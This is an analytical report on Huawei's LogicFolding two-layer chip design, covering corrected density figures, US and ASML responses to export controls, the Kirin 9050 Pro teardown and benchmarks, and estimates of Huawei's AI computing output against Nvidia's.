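Wu Zihao of Ronghe Semiconductor Consulting told Caixin that Huawei's formula for transistor density uses a higher coefficient than the standard one, which inflates the result by 35.7%. Dividing Huawei's 238 MTr/mm² by 1.357 gives about 175 MTr/mm² for Kirin 2026. The 35.7% figure agrees well with the teardown of the previous chip by Ahmad and Wagner, who measured 113 MTr/mm² where Huawei's formula gives 155.

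With the corrected figure, Kirin 2026 can be compared with TSMC's single-layer processes:

| Chip or process | Layers | Density, usual measure (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 1 | 113 |
| As dense as TSMC's 5 nm | 1 | 138 |
| Kirin 2026, by Wu's correction | 2 | 175 |
| TSMC N3P | 1 | about 224 |

By this measure, folding puts Huawei ahead of the process it lost access to in 2020 but 22% short of TSMC's 3 nm class. Caixin reported that a density of 238 would match Intel's most advanced process, 18A. If Intel's figure uses the usual measure, Huawei's density no longer matches it after Wu's correction.

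Zhang Binlei of the Chinese firm ZICC accepted that the design was an engineering breakthrough but objected to the comparison with a 1.4 nm process. Zhang argued that changes to a chip's architecture cannot remove the basic difference in performance between generations of transistor, an objection that does not depend on whether the density figures are correct.

Caixin reported He Tingbo's claim that the yield of Kirin 2026 was already slightly better than its predecessor's. Stacking whole wafers normally lowers yield, so her claim can be true only if SMIC reduced defects on each layer or Huawei added enough spare circuits to make up for the second layer. The claim is hard to judge without a yield figure for either chip, because the predecessor's yield may have been low.

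Zhang at Sinolytics also wrote that if Huawei shows a credible way to keep improving chips without the best lithography, 3D packaging equipment and advanced design software could face closer scrutiny and tighter export restrictions. Burke listed further controls on packaging equipment among the questions to watch, but did not predict whether they would be imposed.

### What US officials said

The Commerce Department, BIS and the House Select Committee on China are not known to have commented directly and publicly on LogicFolding. Their statements in the weeks after the keynote dealt with enforcing existing rules and closing loopholes in them.

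On 2 June John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, praised the administration for blocking sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China (House Select Committee on China, 2026). On 17 June BIS (2026) announced that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million over shipments of about $72 million worth of tiny mechanical sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates between September 2020 and September 2024. Bosch exported these goods from outside the United States, so the case depended on the Foreign Direct Product Rule. On 6 August Moolenaar wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asking the agency to make sure that chipmakers check who their customers are (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

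All three actions concern goods that Chinese companies buy from abroad, whereas LogicFolding is a claim about what China can make at home. Most of the result is due in 2031. US officials' silence is weak evidence either way, because they may have seen no reason to respond to a roadmap or may have preferred not to publicize it.

Their earlier statements give a better idea of what they thought of Huawei's chips. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He also warned against a false sense of security, because China was "catching up quickly", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In December 2025 Moolenaar sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a more confident letter. The House Select Committee on China (2025) summarized it under a headline about a "weak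 Chinese chip sector" and credited American export controls for China's lag. Moolenaar argued that Huawei's flagship AI chip was not really a Chinese achievement, since the evidence suggested that it came from Taiwan and South Korea. The teardown of the Ascend 910C supports him on that chip, because it found logic dies from TSMC and Korean memory. It is less relevant to the Kirin phone processors, which SMIC makes.

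### The claim that an EUV machine had reached China

In June 2026 Lutnick raised a separate concern with ASML. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the talks, that Lutnick told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (NL Times, 2026) also relies on Bloomberg, so the two Dutch reports amount to one source.

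ASML denied this, saying it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. It added that the machines are about the size of a school bus, that it builds few of them, and that they need constant servicing, so nobody could move one unnoticed or run one without ASML's knowledge.

The US government has published no evidence. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions, including one about whether it had proof that such a machine was in China. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they had signs that ASML was not acting in good faith. They mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment but declined to give details because the information was sensitive. Gore-Langton noted that US officials had raised similar suspicions before without producing evidence. Liu reported that industry observers met the story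 with scepticism and some ridicule.

Part of the dispute may be about definitions. ASML denies exporting parts specially designed for EUV, while the officials spoke more loosely of equipment related to EUV. That might include parts that also fit other machines, in which case both statements could be true. ASML has a strong argument against the claim about a complete machine, based on the machine's size and need for servicing. A customer elsewhere could in theory resell its machine, but ASML would notice when the machine no longer needed ASML's engineers.

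There is also no sign of EUV in SMIC's products. The shape of the finest wires in the Kirin 9030 suggests quadruple patterning, which a factory with a working EUV machine would have good reason to avoid on those layers. This makes it unlikely that SMIC was using EUV for the chips it sold in late 2025, though a laboratory in China could still have a machine or parts of one.

The dispute came less than four weeks after Huawei's keynote, but neither Gore-Langton nor Liu reports that Lutnick was reacting to LogicFolding, and Gore-Langton wrote that it was unclear why the issue had come up again. Huawei had claimed that it could do without EUV. Liu mentioned the tau law only as one of several approaches that Chinese companies were trying because they could not buy EUV machines and were finding the best DUV machines harder to get.

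### Fouquet's warning

ASML does not appear to have commented directly on LogicFolding, but its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, discussed the effect of the controls in a September interview with the Financial Times. The Russian business news agency Prime reported on the interview on 28 September in *Глава ASML предупредил о последствиях чрезмерных ограничений на торговлю* (2026).

According to a Chinese translation of his remarks by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Fouquet accepted that governments may restrict some technologies for obvious and legitimate reasons. But he said that governments that go too far get the opposite of what they intended, because customers who see no hope of buying what they need will work harder on their own technology and may eventually become strong competitors.

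The quotations in Sputnik's report refer to China in general, but *ASML* (Jin, 2026), a Russian technology site's summary of the interview, names Huawei among the companies that the restrictions could push to develop their own technology. Jin also reports that Fouquet said an EUV machine would be hard to copy because it has more than 100,000 components and depends on about 200 key suppliers and about 2,000 companies in all, including Zeiss for the optics, Trumpf for the lasers and VDL for precision parts.

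These two points are in tension, because if an EUV machine is so hard to reproduce, denying it to China should work for a long time. Fouquet's warning makes more sense for immersion DUV machines, which are simpler and which China can still buy. A Chinese factory that can order an immersion machine from ASML has little reason to try an inferior Chinese one, and without orders from such factories, a Chinese toolmaker has less money and less practice. By October ASML was making the same argument against the MATCH Act, the US bill that would restrict its sales of immersion machines to China. In the remarks that Sputnik and Jin reported, Fouquet did not ask for permission to sell EUV machines to China.

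ASML also has money at stake. It expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang Weilan, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That share was down from 29.1% in 2025 but still large, so Fouquet would have reason to oppose further controls even if he thought they would work. His warning is still informed, because ASML knows its own machines better than anyone, and a Chinese competitor would hurt it more than most.

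### The argument that the controls backfired

Fouquet was warning about future restrictions, but Huawei's leaders went further and credited the existing ones with China's progress. Soon after the LogicFolding announcement, Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu), then Huawei's rotating chairman, was asked how the company had come up with the idea. He said that without American pressure "we wouldn't have done something like this". He thanked the United States for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. The remarks were online by the end of May and spread in early June through reports such as *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026).

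Before LogicFolding, Xu had similarly predicted that the sanctions would cause China's chip industry to be "reborn" (PhoneArena, *Huawei's chairman says U.S. sanctions will lead to the rebirth*). Americans have made the argument too. Huang told reporters in Taiwan in 2025 that export control had been a failure (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*). In *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China's Chip Breakthroughs* (2026), the Washington think tank ITIF cited its October 2025 report on how the controls had helped Huawei and hurt American companies.

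The economic part of the argument is that Chinese factories had few demanding customers before the controls, because Chinese companies bought the best foreign chips and Huawei had TSMC make the chips it designed. The controls forced these buyers to use Chinese suppliers, even if the products were worse. The suppliers earned more and spent some of it on research, which improved their products. Tom's Hardware described this process for AI chips, putting Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 95% before the controls and zero by 2026. SMIC gained in the same way from Huawei, which became a large customer that could not go elsewhere.

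Huawei could not keep shrinking transistors, so it had to look for other ways to improve its chips. According to Zhang at Sinolytics, the company itself says it might not have pursued τ scaling so firmly if it had kept stable access to EUV.

The Chinese government caused part of Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market, which makes that loss less clear evidence about the effects of US export controls. Tom's Hardware reported that the United States later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under licence, for a 25% fee. Beijing then told Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and ordered customs officers to stop H200s at the border. American controls did not directly cause those lost sales, although they may have persuaded Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers.

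Xu's thanks are also hard to take at face value. Even after the success of the Mate 60 Pro, Huawei expected to sell only about a sixth as many phones in 2023 as it had in 2019. His thanks may express pride in how Huawei responded to that loss. Huawei would also benefit if Americans came to believe that the controls help it, whether or not that is true, because the US may then relax them.

### Whether China would have done it anyway

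China wanted its own advanced chip industry long before it lost access to foreign technology. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei's effort began in 2003, according to Caixin, when its founder, Ren Zhengfei, chose He Tingbo to build up its ability to design chips. SMIC tried to buy an EUV machine in 2018 as part of this drive. So the controls cannot have caused China's ambition, and some of the progress since 2019 would have happened without them.

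The early start of China's self-sufficiency drive counters the claim that US export controls created its chip industry, but the controls may still have sped up the drive and the industry's growth. Government money was available in 2014, yet Huawei kept using TSMC for its best chips until the United States stopped it in 2020. Huawei had also worked mainly on chip design since 2003, which is a different skill from manufacturing. After the 2020 cutoff, China's most capable chip designer had to make Chinese manufacturing work.

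AMD and TSMC developed stacking without pressure from export controls. Without the controls, Huawei could probably have bought the technique from TSMC, as AMD did, and used it with better transistors. The argument is hard to settle because the controls may have made Huawei's chips worse but improved China's factories by giving them more experience in making chips.

### Delay as the aim

Supporters of the controls can reply that the aim was to keep China behind, and that the controls may still slow a determined competitor. In 2022 Jake Sullivan described the goal as the largest possible lead in advanced chips. That goal is compatible with Chinese progress, as long as the United States and its allies make more progress or start from further ahead.

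In a letter to Lutnick in August 2025, described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, Moolenaar asked for limits that would hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of that of the United States. He also proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which American companies could sell China AI chips only slightly better than the best that China can mass-produce. The threshold would rise as Chinese chips improved.

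This proposal relies on part of the backfire argument. Its purpose, according to the committee's headline, is to keep China dependent on American technology, which makes sense only if customers with no foreign supplier would turn to Chinese ones. Fouquet's remark about hopelessness rests on the same idea. For lithography, this reasoning would support selling China machines somewhat better than its own while withholding EUV, which is close to what ASML was doing in 2026.

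There is good evidence of delay. In late 2025, SMIC's best process was still less dense than the 5 nm process TSMC had brought into production in 2020. Tom's Hardware wrote, in the same article that reported Xu's thanks, that the chip ban had set Chinese AI back by a few years. Bloomberg wrote more cautiously in its report on the keynote that the controls had "somewhat" curbed China's progress in AI.

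The evidence that the controls will eventually leave China stronger consists mostly of plans, such as Huawei's roadmap for 2031, and confident predictions by people like Ren Zhengfei. In November 2026, Ren told the New York Times that China would overtake the United States in chips, and asked the newspaper to pass on his thanks to President Trump. Stan (2026), in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, compared this with an Epoch AI estimate that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. So far, China has been delayed by several years and has not overtaken the United States. The controls could still fail later if China ends up with suppliers that they can no longer reach.

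### Others can stack too

Huang's point that TSMC already stacks chips also has a bearing on whether LogicFolding can close the gap. A second full layer doubles the density of either company's process:

| Process | One layer | Two full layers |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 113 MTr/mm² | 226 MTr/mm² |
| TSMC N3P | 224 MTr/mm² | 448 MTr/mm² |

With two full layers, SMIC would match a single layer of N3P. If TSMC's customers also stack two layers, they regain their twofold lead. Stacking can reduce Huawei's disadvantage only while Huawei uses more layers than its competitors or fills them better. The transistors in a stack of dense layers also still use less energy, which preserves some of the advantage in heat.

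Whether competitors will stack layers depends on the product. AMD already does so for AI chips, which sell for high prices. For a phone processor, a company with access to TSMC's newest process may find one dense layer cheaper than two. In that market, Huawei could catch up in density for a while, but it would use more silicon per chip.

In August, Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist said that Western companies, including Nvidia, were approaching physical limits that they could not overcome, according to China Daily's *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (2026). If transistors stopped shrinking everywhere, the gap between SMIC's layers and TSMC's would stop growing, and SMIC could slowly narrow it. But TSMC planned to start mass production at 1.4 nm in 2028, and its customers could also stack layers made with that process.

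The comparison with TSMC matters most if the controls are meant to maintain a lead over China. The 2022 rules also had the narrower purpose of keeping China from making certain chips with military uses. If a folded chip from SMIC is good enough for a particular weapon or AI system, the controls have failed to prevent that use, even if TSMC's customers have chips twice as dense.

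## September and October 2026: the first LogicFolding chip is taken apart

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, its first chip built with LogicFolding, on 7 September 2026. Until then, almost every figure for the chip had come from Huawei. Within a month, outside testers had measured its speed and cut it open. They found that it uses much less power than its predecessor. They also found that its lower layer holds mostly memory, so Huawei has folded less logic than the name suggests.

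### Two launches

The chip first appeared in the Mate XT 2, a phone whose screen folds into three panels. It was the first time in six years that Huawei had introduced a new Kirin chip at a flagship launch, according to Li and Ma's Global Times article *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance* (2026).

Huawei said the Mate XT 2 performed 42% better overall than the phone it replaced, the Mate XTs, which TrendForce pointed out had a Kirin 9020. Single-core performance rose by 24% and multi-core performance by 52%. Because SMIC made the Kirin 9020 on N+2, the 42% includes the move to N+3 as well as any gain from folding. TechNode (2026) reported a claim more directly related to folding, that the data paths of the network connecting the chip's main blocks take up 55% less area.

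On 1 October Huawei launched the Mate 90 series, but only the most expensive models got the folded chip. IT Home gave the line-up and Huawei's performance figures, which compare each phone with the previous model:

| Phone | Processor | Folded chip | Gain in overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 90 | Kirin 9030 | No | 27% |
| Mate 90 Pro | Kirin 9035 | No | 20% |
| Mate 90 Pro Max | Kirin 9050 Pro | Yes | 31% |
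| Mate 90 RS | Kirin 9050 Pro | Yes | – |

The standard Mate 90, which doesn't have a folded chip, gained nearly as much as the Pro Max, so these percentages are a poor guide to what folding achieves.

### What sits on each layer

Kurnal Insights, a chip analysis firm, published microscope photographs of the chip's two dies on 30 September. Each die measures 11.13 × 10.84 mm, or about 120.65 mm². Such photographs show where the main blocks are, because memory forms regular arrays that look different from logic. Geekerwan, a Chinese channel that tests hardware, had a laboratory slice the chip open and then rebuilt its interior as a 3D model. Bùi described the results in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*.

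Copper-to-copper hybrid bonding joins the two dies, as Huawei had said in May. The upper die does the computing. The lower one holds the cache, the input and output circuits, and the circuits that generate clock signals.

The layout resembles AMD's V-Cache, but AMD's extra die adds only to the third level of cache, which is large and relatively slow. The first two levels stay beside the logic of each core. Huawei has moved those two levels as well. In the chip's fastest core, most of the circuits that carry out instructions are on the upper die, and the first two levels of cache are on the lower die, directly beneath the circuits that load and store data. Bùi reports that the graphics processor, image processor, NPU and modem also span both dies.

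A core needs data from its first-level cache within a few clock cycles, so any delay between the layers would slow almost everything it does. According to Leiphone, Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's mobile chip products, said in October that the connection between a core and these caches is a typical critical path. By that account, Huawei has folded one of the paths that limit clock speed, which V-Cache does not do.

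Full LogicFolding would divide the logic gates of a single block between the layers. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asked how much logic the chip stacks. Judging by the teardown, it doesn't stack much. Huawei has mostly separated logic from the memory it uses, which puts the chip somewhere between V-Cache and the design that He Tingbo described in May.

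The connections between the dies are much denser than AMD's. The Taiwanese technology site kocpc gives a bonding pitch of 1.5 μm for Huawei and less than 15 μm for TSMC's SoIC. A tenfold difference in pitch would mean a hundred times as many connections in the same area, but the TSMC figure is an upper limit, so Huawei's lead may be smaller.

Geekerwan also counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs) in the lower die. At the failure and repair rates Huawei gave in May, fewer than 1% of chips would be left with a broken TSV, so TSVs should have little effect on yield.

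The clear zones around the through-silicon vias (TSVs) use about 8% of the lower die's usable area, or up to 120 μm² per TSV. That is equivalent to a square 11 μm on a side, whereas He Tingbo's paper called for a clear zone of less than 1.5 μm. The first chip may have looser spacing than the paper describes, or the layout may waste some of the area around the TSVs.

### Two processes in one chip

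Geekerwan concluded that SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower die on N+2. A commentator who posts as Taog_1575 reached the same conclusion from Kurnal's photographs. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it. TechInsights is not known to have published a teardown of the new chip, though it identified the process used to make the earlier Kirin 9030 and has published *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

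If the conclusion is right, it conflicts with Huawei's claim, reported by Li, of a 55% gain in density "at the same process node". That claim would hold only for the upper die. The maximum density of a two-layer chip of this kind would also be lower. By Huawei's formula, N+2 has a density of about 126 MTr/mm², so full layers of N+3 and N+2 would reach about 281 MTr/mm², compared with 310 for two layers of N+3.

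Huawei's figure of 238 MTr/mm² is still unconfirmed. Huawei's formula uses the dimensions of logic cells, but much of the lower die is memory, which packs transistors differently. Die sizes alone are therefore not enough to check the figure.

An older process suits the lower die because memory gains less than logic from a finer process, and N+2 needs fewer patterning passes. It also saves capacity on SMIC's most advanced lines, since each folded chip needs about 121 mm² of N+3 silicon, compared with about 140 mm² for the single-layer Kirin 9030. A shortage of N+3 capacity would therefore limit production less than the chip's total area suggests, as long as SMIC has N+2 capacity to spare.

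### The silicon cost

IT Home compared each new die with the 122 mm² die of the Kirin 9030S, but Huawei's density comparison uses the Kirin 9030 Pro, and the Kirin 9030 die measures about 140 mm². The table therefore compares silicon use against both sizes. It assumes that both older chips have a density of 155 MTr/mm² by Huawei's formula, that this density applies across the whole die, and that every chip works.

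| | Older chip, 122 mm² | Older chip, 140 mm² | Kirin 9050 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total silicon | 122 mm² | 140 mm² | 241 mm² |
| Density by Huawei's formula | 155 MTr/mm² | 155 MTr/mm² | 238 MTr/mm² |
| Transistors at that density | 18.9 billion | 21.7 billion | 28.7 billion |
| Silicon per billion transistors | 6.5 mm² | 6.5 mm² | 8.4 mm² |

(The formula overstates the number of transistors on a real chip, so only the ratios matter.)

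Huawei uses twice as much silicon for about 50% more transistors when compared with the smaller chip, and 72% more silicon for 32% more transistors when compared with the larger one. In both cases, each transistor takes 30% more silicon than before. Counting the area of both dies that SMIC prints, the density is 119 MTr/mm² rather than 238, compared with 155 on the older chip.

Defects raise the cost further. Suppose 70% of the 140 mm² dies worked and both new dies have the same defect density. About 74% of the new dies would then work, but only 54% of the stacks would have two working dies. Each working chip would take 2.2 times as much silicon as before, and each transistor in it 1.7 times as much.

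The actual yield may be higher, because a chip can replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones, and the lower die is mostly memory. He Tingbo's claim that the chip has a slightly better yield than its predecessor is therefore more plausible than it would be if both layers were all logic. But Huawei has not published a yield for either chip. In October, Xu said only that Huawei would work with its partners to improve yield.

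Taog_1575 thought the yield of the finished stack might still be low, judging by Huawei's use of the chip only in its top models. That is possible, but phone makers often reserve their best processor for expensive models even when they could make more of the chips. Huawei is not known to have said how many it has made.

### Speed

Geekerwan tested the chip in the Mate XT 2 with Geekbench 7, a program that measures the speed of one core and then of all the cores together. iFeng's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) published the scores:

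| Chip | Launched | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Huawei Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

On one core, Huawei's chip has 53% of the speed of Apple's 2025 chip, the A19 Pro, and is slower than the 2023 chips from both Apple and Qualcomm. With all cores running, it reaches 81% of the A19 Pro's score and beats Apple's 2023 chip, the A17 Pro, by 5%, though it has nine cores and the A17 Pro has six.

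These scores probably understate the chip's speed. The test program was not yet adapted to Huawei's operating system, the phone kept its faster cores below their top speed, and its thin folding body limited cooling. iFeng estimated that the real performance was 10% to 15% higher. Adding 15% would raise the single-core score to about 2,085, still 39% below the A19 Pro.

The comparison includes no rival chips from 2026. Jin, writing for the Russian site iXBT, reported that Apple's 2026 chip, the A20 Pro, was still far ahead. Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications praised the Kirin but told the Global Times that Apple's chips, made on TSMC's 2 nm process, still led in single-core speed. Ma Jihua, another analyst in the same article, said the Kirin could match the best from Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, but Geekerwan's single-core scores do not support that.

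In Geekerwan's test, the new chip was 14% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro on one core and 20% faster on all cores. Huawei claims a 25% gain in CPU performance, according to Leiphone. The 14% single-core gain is close to the 12.7% increase in top clock speed, but because the phone limited its cores' performance, the test cannot show how much of the gain came from the clock.

### Power

The independent results support Huawei's claims most strongly on power. Geekerwan found that the CPU used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same clock speed, close to the 33% that Huawei's voltage reduction alone would save. According to iFeng, the CPU's basic design had not changed much and SMIC had no new process generation. Folding is therefore the most likely reason the chip can run at a lower voltage, although Huawei also changed how it adjusts the clock's timing.

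The chip was made without EUV, but with several cores running it was almost as efficient as the Dimensity 9400, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process. In games it performed about as well as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite from 2024 while using much less power.

Apple is still well ahead in efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner measured an advantage of about 5.4 times for Apple's low-power core over Huawei's fastest core. If Huawei's core now uses 41% less power for the same work, as the company says, that advantage falls to about 3.2 times.

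The NPU, which runs AI programs, improved the most. Geekerwan measured 67.7 trillion operations a second, compared with 29 trillion for the previous chip. Much of the gain came from the extra cores that folding made room for.

iFeng also called the chip the first in a phone to run an AI model with 30 billion parameters directly on the device. Leiphone's explanation shows that this depended largely on software. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only some of its parts for each step. The phone keeps the parts it needs in working memory and the rest in storage, so the model takes up less than 2.5 GB of additional working memory instead of about 15 GB.

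### The gap with Apple

The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that the Kirin 9050 Pro had narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple in mobile chips from about four years to about three, according to iFeng's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026). Bernstein called the chip an underestimated breakthrough and attributed the progress more to its architecture than to any shrinking of transistors. It warned that yield and heat were still problems for mass production.

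Three years is a fair estimate of how far the Kirin trails Apple in multi-core speed. In Geekbench 6, an older version of the test, it outscored the A17 Pro, which Apple had launched three years earlier. On a single core, it scored a third lower than the A17 Pro in Geekerwan's test, so that gap is longer than three years.

To cut the gap by a year in one generation, Huawei had to make as much progress in one year as Apple makes in about two. It may struggle to repeat this, because it can add a second layer only once and its roadmap shows density rising only slowly until 2030.

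Competitors may also adopt the method. Downing cited a Bloomberg report in October that Qualcomm would license the patents behind LogicFolding. This suggests Huawei's patents have commercial value, though companies sometimes take licences to avoid lawsuits and do not always use the technology. If Qualcomm did use LogicFolding, it could stack denser layers than SMIC can make.

### From a phone chip to an AI chip

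Huawei delivered the phone chip on schedule, but its 2031 targets depend on advances that this chip does not include. The chip has neither a second layer full of logic nor a third layer. Leiphone reported that Huawei did not name an equivalent process node for the chip at its October briefing. When asked how many layers were possible, Xu did not give a limit.

The folded AI chip that Huawei plans for around 2030 is the Ascend 990, according to TrendForce. Some of what Huawei has learned should carry over to it. SMIC and its partners have now bonded wafers for a product on sale, and Huawei's engineers have designed a working chip across two layers. AI chips can also benefit from short connections to memory and from running many circuits at low voltage.

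The phone chip's yield is harder to carry over to AI chips, which are much larger. At the defect rate assumed above, 54% of the phone stacks would work. With dies of 400 mm², about the size of those in the Ascend 950, 36% of single dies would work but only 13% of two-layer stacks. Spare circuits could raise both figures.

The phone is also a weak test of whether LogicFolding chips overheat. Most of the chip's logic is on one layer, with memory below, and memory usually produces less heat per unit area than logic. Critics expected overheating in chips with busy logic on both layers, an arrangement this chip largely avoids. A phone can also slow down when it gets hot, whereas AI chips in a data centre must run at high power for long periods.

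He Tingbo acknowledged in May that Huawei still had to prevent overheating in everything from mobile chips to AI data centres, according to Counterpoint Research's *China's Huawei reveals chip design breakthrough amid US sanctions* (2026). Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint, said cost, power, heat and system integration were major challenges, especially for AI servers.

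## AI chips to 2031: what LogicFolding changes in the gap with Nvidia

The computing power available to Chinese AI companies matters much more to US strategy than Huawei's phones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that chip export controls are really about AI, and that computing power should be the main measure of the competition. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves AI hardware as the main American advantage. The computing power needed to train a leading AI model has also grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, so a country whose chip supply grows more slowly falls further behind. McGuire helped run technology policy at the White House under President Biden and wants to keep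 the controls.

The quantity to compare is a simple product:

computing power produced = performance per chip × number of chips

LogicFolding could raise the performance of each chip, but its extra silicon and lower yield could reduce the number of chips.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI compared Huawei with Nvidia in a 2026 study written before Huawei revised its AI chip plans in September. Epoch AI measured computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and performs up to 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (FP8). Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 H100e. The older Ascend 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI compared it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers.

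To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI worked out how much memory Huawei could obtain, because it considers memory the scarcest part. Its median estimate for 2026 is as follows:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
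| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

(Epoch AI gives the chip numbers and the totals. The split in the last column comes from counting each Ascend 950 as 0.51 H100e and assigning the rest to the 910C.)

On these figures, over 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory that it cannot legally replace. The split also implies that a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e, so Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is weaker than the 910C. The 950 has 40% less logic silicon. McGuire thought this decline could mean that SMIC was struggling to make powerful AI chips, and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier ones.

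Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. That would be 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei makes, with 6.6 times as much computing power per chip on average. Nvidia's chips would therefore have about 26 times as much computing power in total as Huawei's.

Huawei's share reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The weakest part of the estimate is the amount of smuggled memory, which Epoch AI inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. Epoch AI calls this figure highly speculative, but smuggled memory accounts for only about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips. The total also agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of how many chips Huawei expected to ship.

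H100-equivalents probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do, because they measure theoretical peak speed. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, compared with about 80% on paper. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing output at 80%, so all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

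McGuire had reached a similar result a few months earlier. He assumed that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which he considered very generous. Huawei's output would then be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With half as many chips, it would be under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. The two analyses are not fully independent, since both rely on the companies' published roadmaps and on estimates from SemiAnalysis.

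### Why memory is the tighter limit

A logic die can work only as fast as memory supplies it with data. HBM is fast because its stacked memory dies sit right beside the logic die and connect to it through thousands of fine wires. The US controls of December 2024 barred China from buying the best HBM as a separate product. McGuire points out that Nvidia's H200 processor, which the United States now allows into China, contains HBM that nobody may legally export there on its own.

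Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When an AI model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of computation but relatively little memory traffic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, rereading its parameters from memory for each piece. Huawei sells the 950PR, which has slower memory, for the first task and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which suits the second task and training.

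The stockpile of foreign HBM was due to run out in 2026, and Chinese replacements were late. In October CXMT, China's largest maker of conventional memory, was preparing to produce HBM3E, the type in the H200. Only 20% to 30% of its chips met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Reuters relied on two unnamed people for these details, but Huawei and three Chinese competitors had also raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%, which pointed to a severe shortage.

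*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume at the end of November. Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. This casts some doubt on Epoch AI's assumption that Chinese HBM would be enough for 240,000 chips in 2026. Without those chips, Huawei's output would be about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

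Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT would start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumed Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it, plus everything from a smaller maker, XMC. It allowed five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished AI chip, which means that much of each year's new capacity counts only in the following year.

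The model separates Nvidia's lead into two factors:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

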